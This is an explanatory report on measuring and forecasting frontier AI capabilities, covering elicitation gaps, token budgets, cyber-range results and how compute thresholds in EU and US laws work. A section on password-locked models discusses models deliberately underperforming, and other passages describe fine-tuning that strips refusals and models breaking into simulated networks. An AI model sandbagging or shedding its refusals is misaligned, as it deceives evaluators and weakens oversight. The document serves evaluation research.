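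METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, so the model's 5% score is probably too low and the estimate of OpenAI's contribution too high. METR's own 8-point gain may also be too low, because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which did not offer reinforcement learning.

A later comparison also found little gain from commercial scaffolds. METR (2026) measured time horizons with its own general-purpose scaffolds and with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which the two companies have optimised for their own models. When METR resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code, from 8 million to 32 million, barely changed the preliminary result.

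The commercial scaffolds may have scored lower because they were run without a user. People normally use them interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when nobody was there to reply. Still, for ordinary software tasks, a tester with a decent simple scaffold would probably gain little by switching to a commercial one.

### What larger budgets added

The inference budget has become a more serious source of error, at least in cybersecurity. METR's GPT-4 agents stopped improving before they had used 500,000 tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports work with the security company Irregular, models released from November 2025 onwards were still improving at 50 million tokens. They could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget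 rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

McFadyen and colleagues looked for the same effect in other fields. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI large budgets on five benchmarks, with five runs per task in each condition. The models could answer more than once, and a run counted as solved if any answer was right. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget to the largest one tested.

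| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

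The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their usual token budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, the usual budget is tiny, yet using 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems.

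For cybersecurity, the researchers reused results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores at that budget are only lower bounds on their ability. AISI also tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

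A token cap lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. Under a fixed cap, the model gets a full attempt at short tasks but runs out of tokens partway through long ones, which include the attacks that security agencies worry about most.

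The token cap therefore affects a model's time horizon, which AISI measures as the length of cyber task the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

A token cap flattens the trend as well as lowering scores, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Over the past year of releases, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with the larger token budget. With the smaller budget, AISI had earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months, or about sixfold growth in a year. A trend 60% steeper than that would mean about 17-fold growth.

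AISI keeps the 2.5 million cap for its time-horizon measurements anyway, because without it the models fail too rarely for AISI to calculate a horizon. The cap makes models comparable, but the results fall far below the most a model can do.

Larger budgets may help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared the effect of spending on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and BOTS v1, in which a model investigates security incidents. Success on Cybench rose with the budget. On BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at relatively low cost, and more expensive runs did not reliably do better. The comparison covers only two benchmarks, but it fits AISI's suspicion about checking, since an attacker usually knows at once whether an exploit worked.

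### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

Testers rarely know how much ability they have missed, but they can test an elicitation method by hiding an ability on purpose and trying to recover it. Researchers train a model to act like a weaker one unless the prompt contains a password, then try to restore its full performance without the password. METR's guidelines suggest running a whole evaluation on such a "password-locked" model to check that the lock doesn't affect the score. The exercise also simulates cases where a developer has tuned a model to fail a particular test or a model underperforms deliberately.

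*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often fully recovered the locked ability, and could even recover others locked with different passwords. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less dependably, because it requires the locked model to succeed sometimes by accident. Demonstrations also have a limit, because nobody can write good ones for a task that no person can do.

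*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) used models trained so that their hidden abilities were harder to recover. The right prompts still recovered these abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a programming task. Combining techniques helped, but the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

Many outside testers get only the access that an ordinary customer has, so their lower bound is often looser than the developer's. These experiments were easier than real testing in one respect, because the researchers knew what the model could do with the password and could tell when they had recovered everything. Someone testing a new model doesn't know its full abilities in advance, so they can't tell how much they have missed.

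### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b with its own training tools to find the worst case before release. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while answering questions. In early tests, it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI used o3 to insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. The model improved substantially, partly because it stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It still fell short of the experts at debugging protocols. On four outside tests run with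 SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3.

Training gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges barely improved its cybersecurity performance. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful runs and choosing among several actions added no more than four points. In the simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints.

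OpenAI concluded that the model was below its "High" level and released it. METR had reviewed the method in advance under a nondisclosure agreement, and could suggest only changes that were feasible within 14 business days. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company declined to try choosing among several answers on every evaluation because it expected little further gain.

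METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published what would count as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally, but it did not share them or the reasons for them. Outsiders can't judge whether a score is safe without knowing the threshold, even if the elicitation was perfect.

Other critics accepted the method but doubted the conclusion. Thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, called this kind of fine-tuning mandatory for open models, but thought one biology result looked like a potentially substantial jump over existing open models. He also objected, as Wallace and colleagues warn, that small increases in capability add up if each company may release a model slightly better than the last one available. Thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who led the password-locking study, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests and thought the release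 made the world safer on balance, but saw about a 25% chance that people would judge the model "High" in hindsight.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing open models, so they underestimated what those models could do. This made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, which is an error on the cautious side. But they also underestimated the absolute level of danger from gpt-oss, because the training sets were small, the scaffolds were basic, and the cyber data included no real, previously unknown flaws. Their result is therefore still a lower bound, though a much tighter one than a test of the released model would have given.

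### Whether heavy elicitation exaggerates the risk

Few criminals have OpenAI's training software or millions of dollars for computing. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. A score from such a test may therefore reflect capabilities that very few attackers could obtain.

The objection is about which budget B to use. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a model's absolute ceiling is increasingly hard to find, and that developers are instead asking what a person with given resources could elicit in a given time. AISI similarly considers attackers who differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to compute. A single model could then have several scores, perhaps one for a novice with a chat window and another for a state agency that can fine-tune it.

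The objection has some force for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Most attackers can't retrain it and must first get past its refusals, so a score from a fully fine-tuned version overstates what they could do unless someone steals the weights. The objection is much weaker for an open model, because one skilled group can do the fine-tuning and publish the result for everyone else. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Goemans and colleagues add that once someone has worked out a good scaffold, the method spreads freely.

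Money is not much of an obstacle in cybersecurity either. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Testing is expensive because it takes many tasks and repeats, while an attacker may need only one success. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of their professional-level set. At roughly $10 per attempt, a figure taken from other models, that would cost under $4,000 per challenge. They point out that so many attempts would be risky for an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system, but feasible for one searching open-source code for flaws in private.

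The objection is more persuasive in biology. Majority voting did not improve gpt-oss on the two biology tests where OpenAI tried it, so a richer attacker would have gained nothing that way. Attackers also can't check a laboratory plan as quickly as an exploit, and many of the higher scores in McFadyen and colleagues' study depend on recognising the right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when they weren't. Researchers can measure how much a novice could achieve with a model's help only in trials with people, not from the model's score on biology questions.

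### The gap on test day and growth after release

A model can turn out more dangerous than its test suggested because the testers missed something, or because someone later invented a better way to use it. If t is the time since the test and S is the tester's best score, the total shortfall is

A(B, t) - S = [A(B, 0) - S] + [A(B, t) - A(B, 0)]

The first bracket is the elicitation gap on the day of the test, and the second is growth since then. Suppose a tester reports that the bug-finding model succeeds 10% of the time, but with a debugger and a longer run it would have succeeded 60% of the time that same day. Two years later, a new scaffold raises the same model to 75%. Better testing would have revealed the missing 50 points but not the other 15, because the scaffold didn't exist yet.

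AISI's jump from 2 hours to 14 belongs in the first bracket, since the testers could have bought the extra tokens at the time. Goemans and colleagues give examples of the second. Qwen3-4B, a very small open model, matched larger reasoning models such as o3-mini when it used a new way of combining many reasoning attempts. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. Goemans and colleagues also worry about gains that a developer can't test for because they depend on classified data or other assets that only governments hold. Falling prices have a similar effect, since the same money buys a longer run.

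A developer can retest a model it hosts on its own servers when a new technique appears, and restrict access if necessary. With an open model, it can only estimate beforehand how much later techniques will add to the model's capabilities, and some company policies add a safety margin for this. There is little evidence on how large the margin should be. METR's guidelines suggest one way to gather more: retest old models with newer techniques and compare the results with what their testers projected.

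## Forecasting across a change in training method

A test can only cover a model that already exists. Governments and companies also have to judge models that nobody has trained yet, so they extend a pattern from past models. A new training method can break that pattern, and the table shows how this affects each kind of forecast.

| Method | Inputs | Output | What goes wrong when training methods change |
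|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Compute and scores of past models | Score at a planned amount of compute | The same compute yields a higher score |
| Other benchmarks | Scores on several tests | Score on the test of interest | Training raises some skills more than others |
| Calendar date | Release dates and scores of the best models | Score at a future date | The slope changes, and the error grows every month |
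| Small or fine-tuned models | Results from a series of cheap runs | Ability of a large model before training ends | The fitted curve describes the old method |
| Expert judgement | Whatever the expert knows | A probability or a date | The expert's experience comes from older models |

### From training compute to a score

The simplest forecast from compute fits a line to past scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI and used it to study three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family the training recipe stayed the same. On average they found

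C = 0.168 × ln F + b

C is a capability score on the paper's scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. F is training compute in FLOP, and b reflects the quality of the methods. If compute grows fourfold a year and b stays fixed, the score rises by 0.168 × ln 4, or 0.23 units a year. The best models actually gained about 0.55 units a year. A forecaster who knew exactly how much compute developers would use, but assumed their methods would not improve, would have predicted about two-fifths of that gain.

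Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would add about 0.30 units a year, equivalent to reaching the same score with a sixth of the compute each year. This estimate is very uncertain, and depending on the Llama family, the yearly reduction in compute could be anywhere from none to 50-fold.

Zhang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by predicting the best score that post-training can reach, which they call the capability boundary. They match each finished model with the pretraining compute of its base model. Then they fit an S-shaped curve so that 98% of the scores at any given compute fall below it:

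q(z) = y0 + L / (1 + e^(-(a + βz)))

Here q is the ceiling, z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y0 is the ceiling's lowest possible value and L is how far it can rise. Together, a and β set where the rise happens and how steep it is. The fit uses the 98% level because a few outliers would otherwise determine the maximum.

A base model with more compute often scored lower than one with less. The ceiling after post-training rose much more steadily with compute. Part of this contrast is built into the formula, which doesn't allow β to be negative. But the curve also predicted later models slightly better than a version that had a separate ceiling for each band of compute, and so allowed the ceiling to fall as compute increased.

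To test whether the ceiling lasts, Zhang and colleagues divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted the ceiling to one period and checked it against the next. If it held, about 2% of the later models would score above it. On four of the six benchmarks, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. They also tested 2,400 more open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, and the old ceiling was still above the best scores on most tasks.

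This is the strongest evidence that compute keeps some predictive value, since reasoning training spread during those two years. But the checks between periods reached only about three months ahead and covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already used, while regulators want forecasts for larger runs. Including compute also improved accuracy less than one might expect. A single ceiling for all models, regardless of compute, missed its target share by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the curve.

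For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on the mathematics test MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP, and the curve fitted without regard to date gives a MATH ceiling of 54% at that compute. A forecaster who relied on that curve would have been about 40 points too low, though the 54% and 94% figures come from different fits. If finding software flaws resembles mathematics, its ceiling has probably risen too.

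### From other benchmarks

Observational scaling laws predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others. The forecaster reduces the many scores of existing models to one or a few underlying abilities and works out how the test of interest depends on them. The method needs no new training runs or secret compute figures.

Ho and colleagues tried the idea on METR's time horizon. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models with both measurements and kept the rest to check it. The result was

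H = e^(3.69C - 4.58)

H is the time horizon in minutes and C is the capability score. The line explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the typical single benchmark explained 62%.

A single capability score leaves out differences between models. Claude models did better than the score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Post-training can widen such differences because developers choose which problems to train on. Zhang and colleagues found that three factors explained about 95% of the variation on their six benchmarks, but only one of the three rose clearly with pretraining compute. A forecaster who uses compute to estimate general ability, and then general ability to estimate a dangerous skill, learns almost nothing about the other two factors.

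The method also gives little warning because it needs scores from the new model. Forecasters can use it before that model can be tested only if they first predict the general score by date.

### Extending a trend by date

A forecast by date needs only scores and release dates. Ho and colleagues extended their trend of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) for three years and got a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, with a time horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). The 17-week figure fits their formula only if a week has 168 hours. In 40-hour working weeks, the same horizon would be well over a year of work.

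The forecast has been close so far. The ECI scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so one unit is about 24 ECI points and the predicted pace is about 13 points a year. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, that pace gives about 161 in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. The pace that Ho and colleagues measured after April 2024 would have given about 164, so we can't yet distinguish the two paces from the data.

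The time-horizon forecast is harder to score. The formula gives about 8.5 hours for February 2026, while METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at about 12 hours. But METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime. That change alone raised its estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from just under three hours to just under four, and a proportional increase is enough to account for most of the difference.

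All of this happened after reasoning models arrived, so the forecast has not been tested on a change that large. Ho and colleagues also checked what the same method would have predicted in September 2024, just before o1-preview. The prediction for the following year was slightly too low.

An error that looks small on the index can be large in task length. Suppose a forecaster in late 2024 expected the non-reasoning pace of 6 ECI points a year to continue for two years, but the true pace was 14. The forecast gain would be 12 points instead of 28, which is 16 too low. By the formula above, the time horizon doubles with every 0.188 units (ln 2 divided by 3.69), or about 4.5 ECI points. The forecast time horizon would therefore be too short by 3.6 doublings, or a factor of 12.

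If a model starts with a one-hour horizon, the forecaster would expect 6.4 hours, less than a working day. The true figure would be about 77 hours, nearly two working weeks. If a doubling took 5 points, the error would be ninefold. It would also be about ninefold with the slopes of 8 and 15 points that Epoch AI found before and after April 2024.

Forecasts based on published time-horizon trends have missed by similar amounts. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or 11-fold growth in two years. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's 2026 update, puts the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or 100-fold in two. The essay predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's capability index showed no slowdown during 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

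Forecasts have done worse in cybersecurity. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the faster trend. AISI had warned that its fitted curve was not a prediction, but it is hard for readers not to use it as one.

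A forecast depends on the trend's starting date as well as the data. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Over two years, the trend since 2019 implies 5.5-fold growth, while the trend since 2024 implies 18-fold growth.

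These forecasts were all too low, but most of them missed the same speed-up, so they are not independent failures. If progress had slowed in 2024 instead, the same methods would have produced forecasts that were too high.

Even with a correct forecast of time horizon, we may not know when a dangerous capability will arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use the horizon to predict when AI could replace a company's human programmers. They call the weaknesses of this method huge, because nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and extrapolate the uplift minus one. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast, this figure is 0.5, and three doublings would raise it to 4, a fivefold speed-up. Uplift is closer than time horizon to the capability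 of interest, but it is harder to measure than a test score.

### From small models to large ones

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss by training much smaller models with the same methods. Predicting an ability this way is harder because small models often fail every attempt at a difficult task, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Fine-tuning the small models on the task can help, since models with a weak skill may then succeed a few times.

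A forecast based on small models works only if the large model is trained the same way. Suppose a developer fine-tunes five small models on exploit writing and extrapolates their scores to a model 100 times larger. If the large model also gets long reinforcement learning, the forecast may be too low. The developer could repeat the small runs with reinforcement learning, but the large model might not improve by the same amount. In the chess experiments described earlier, the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on how much text the base model had seen.

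Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether signals inside a training run can warn of an ability before it appears. Howe trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their random starting point, and tried to predict when each would learn induction. A model doing induction continues a repeated sequence by looking up what followed it last time. A simpler component that looks back at the previous token forms first, and its appearance gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. Loss ranked the runs just as accurately but gave only 50 steps of warning.

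Howe then changed the artificial language so that looking back at the previous token was useful even without induction. The component now appeared in all ten runs where the data or design prevented induction from forming, causing a false alarm in each. The false alarms disappeared when an alarm also required early signs of copying. In separate experiments, the monitor that best controlled false alarms under the original procedure failed worst when the procedure changed. These models are very small, and nobody has identified a comparable precursor for exploit writing.

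### What experts can add

An expert may know that a company is about to adopt a new training method, which no curve fitted to old scores can reflect. But this knowledge is useful only if the expert can turn it into a calibrated estimate. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey about model use, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR's objections included the small sample and the coarseness and framing of the questions. Its earlier research had also found that such surveys rarely produce calibrated answers. Programmers' own estimates of coding uplift have the same weakness.

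People who build dangerous-capability tests are among the best-informed experts, but their forecasts can still be badly wrong. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The first time AISI used it, two OpenAI models broke in. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

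### The Zero Energy results

Zero Energy imitates the computer network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results, and Constantin lists the typical times and costs.

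| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Several conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and that no security team was watching the network, though it had automated controls. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, but they had no login details or internet access. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

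The head start makes the result less informative about whether a model could break in from outside. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, that advantage can't explain why Sol failed and both Astra models succeeded. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its result of zero is also a lower bound on what it can do.

Training compute would not have predicted the change. OpenAI released Sol in July, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra about four months later, in mid-November. Compute usually grows fourfold a year, or about 1.6-fold in four months, which corresponds to less than two ECI points on the Llama slope.

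Loss would have been a better clue, because OpenAI's base models were improving about seven times faster than before. But OpenAI published its loss figures only on 22 November, after the test. A forecaster who had seen them earlier could reasonably have expected a much better model, but wouldn't have known what it could break into, because no public formula relates loss to the ability to break into a network.

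Extending AISI's trend by date would have predicted less than one doubling of task length between July and November. Nobody knew how far Sol was from succeeding, so nobody could tell whether that would be enough. According to Thesis9, AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges. Ho and colleagues found the same problem with new benchmarks. Until some models do well on a benchmark, their method has too little data to place it on the scale and tends to overestimate its difficulty. A forecaster who uses that estimate will tend to predict the first success too late.

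A modest improvement could account for much of the jump from no successes to complete success. If Sol also had 12 runs, its failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes are compatible with a rate as low as 76%. In an attack with many steps, like the ten-step exploit described earlier, slightly fewer errors at each step could raise the success rate from 22% to 76%.

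But reliability may not be the whole explanation. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. If Sol couldn't do this kind of research at all, counting its errors per step would not have shown how close it was.

Other tests gave mixed results. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, AISI's easier network, so that test had little room to show improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar problem with short tasks. Sol already scored 94% in network attack simulation and 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in both. The two models scored almost the same in evading detection, at 51% and 52%. Irregular found a sharp increase on its harder FrontierCyber tests, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened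 targets.

The clearest warning came from testing an early version of Astra. Before releasing the model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety policy. A model can reach that level if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated Sol one level lower, at "High". The announcement about Astra gave governments and defenders some notice, but only after OpenAI had a model to test.

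### A forecast with separate terms

A forecaster can avoid some of these errors by keeping the sources of progress apart. For time horizons, it is easiest to work in doublings:

log2 H(t) = log2 H0 + e + (p + r) × t + m

H0 is the horizon a tester measures today, H(t) is the horizon forecast for t years from now, and e is the elicitation gap. Pretraining adds p doublings per year, post-training adds r, and m is an allowance for a new method.

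AISI's cyber results give rough values. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million, so e is at least 2.8 doublings. The horizon doubled every 4.7 months, or about 2.6 times a year. Ivanov attributed about half of the improvement in open models to something other than lower loss, which suggests 1.3 doublings a year each for p and r. This is only a starting guess, because Ivanov used a different index and different models.

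| Forecast one year ahead | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Today's capped result and the trend | 12 hours |
| Elicitation gap added | 82 hours |
| New method doubles the pace after six months | 200 hours |
| New method doubles the pace immediately | 480 hours |

In this example, the elicitation gap matters more than a year of progress. The 82-hour figure is probably too low, because AISI's trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget. That steeper trend would give about 240 hours without any new method.

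The forecast depends only on the sum of p and r, but each should change in response to different evidence. If pretraining loss starts falling faster than it did during the period the trend covers, the forecaster should raise p. If reinforcement learning already uses most of a developer's training compute, the forecaster should lower r, because that compute can no longer grow tenfold every few months. A trend fitted to finished models already includes gains from pretraining, so adding a full pretraining gain to it would count gains twice and make the forecast too high.

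The allowance m is the weakest part of the forecast. Epoch's data from December 2021 to December 2025 contain one clear acceleration, which suggests a chance of about one in five each year. But with only one event in four years, the true chance could be anywhere from about 1% to 75%. Giving separate forecasts with and without a new method is more honest than averaging them into one. A safety team planning for 82 hours can then see what would happen if that figure were wrong.

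### Detecting a break early

Ho and colleagues also tested how quickly a forecaster could detect a change in the trend. They generated artificial benchmark results, doubled the rate of progress at a chosen point, and fitted a line with one bend. When noise was moderate and the acceleration affected all models, they could detect the change in two to three months. But when there was no change, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

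Suppose the chance that the trend has really changed is one in four, and the method catches every real change. An alarm then raises that chance to only 47%. If a second measure with the same false-alarm rate and independent errors also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 70%. A forecaster should therefore treat one alarm as a reason to investigate, and look for confirmation in data that the first measure did not use.

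A higher alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. When Ho and colleagues applied their method to real data, they found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024. Their threshold was a factor of two, so the arrival of reasoning models would not have set off the alarm.

The ceiling from Zhang and colleagues offers another check. About 2% of new models should score above it, and they point out that a new kind of recipe would raise that share. If 100 new models were independent, six or more would score above the ceiling by chance less than 2% of the time. But many open models share a base, so forecasters should count the separate families above the ceiling. They should also plot each company separately, because OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have sped up at different times.

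Testers should retest a model whenever its weights change, even if its name doesn't. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. That difference could be due to chance, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. A trend line with one point per model name would miss such changes.

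Testers have to build harder tests before they need them. Zero Energy took five months to build, slightly longer than AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber horizons. Partial scores also help, since a model that completes 25 of 32 steps is closer to success than one that completes 5. Partial scoring is difficult on a range like Zero Energy, which has no planted route and so no fixed list of steps. Once every run succeeds, testers can still track progress through time and cost. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra.

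After a confirmed break, the forecaster should stop using the old slope, but the first few results are rarely enough to estimate a new one. When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded AISI's trend, AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of faster growth. A one-off jump raises every later forecast by the same number of doublings, while faster growth raises forecasts by more each month. Until results from later models show which occurred, a forecaster should publish both projections.

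## How laws count training compute, and which models they miss

Forecasters can revise a projection as soon as they find that a trend has broken, but a compute threshold in a statute stays the same until someone with legal authority changes it, even if the best models no longer need that much compute. In late 2026, the main thresholds were 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in California and New York. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as another US state with a frontier-AI law.

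The laws also differ in which operations they count and how they treat models below the threshold. These details became important in 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that some of its strongest models were below California's threshold.

### What counts toward each threshold

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Their providers must generally keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and gives its provider further duties. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattack and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

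Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The provider can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users.

Total training compute includes all computation meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, according to Recital 111, one of the introductory passages that guide how courts read the Act. The recital gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Reinforcement learning also fits this description.

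California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. According to a guide from the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Both laws therefore count more than pretraining compute, which is all Heim and Koessler recommended counting.

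The table compares the two definitions. Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one, the teacher.

| Computation spent on | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher for distillation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
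| Running the finished model | Does not count | Does not count |

SB 53 has two tiers of duties. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer that meets only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report, while large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets the revenue threshold for a large developer at more than $500 million a year, including affiliates. A catastrophic risk, as the National Law Review explains, is the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. According to the committee's analysis, the law sets no particular safety standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks.

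As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's definitions, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning should count there too. It uses the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test, and its duties start on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments with the legislature. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadline depends on severity. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

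### How 20% more training changes a model's legal status

Take a model pretrained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. If post-training adds 20%, the total is

9 × 10^24 + 1.8 × 10^24 = 1.08 × 10^25

The model is now above the threshold, and its developer has all the extra duties. Any post-training that used more than 11% of the pretraining compute would have been enough to cross it. To reach California's threshold, the developer would have to use 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP for post-training, about ten times as much as for pretraining.

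Adding a scaffold never moves a model across either threshold. In the earlier example, giving the bug-finding model a debugger and an afternoon to work raised its success rate from 10% to 60% but added nothing to its training compute.

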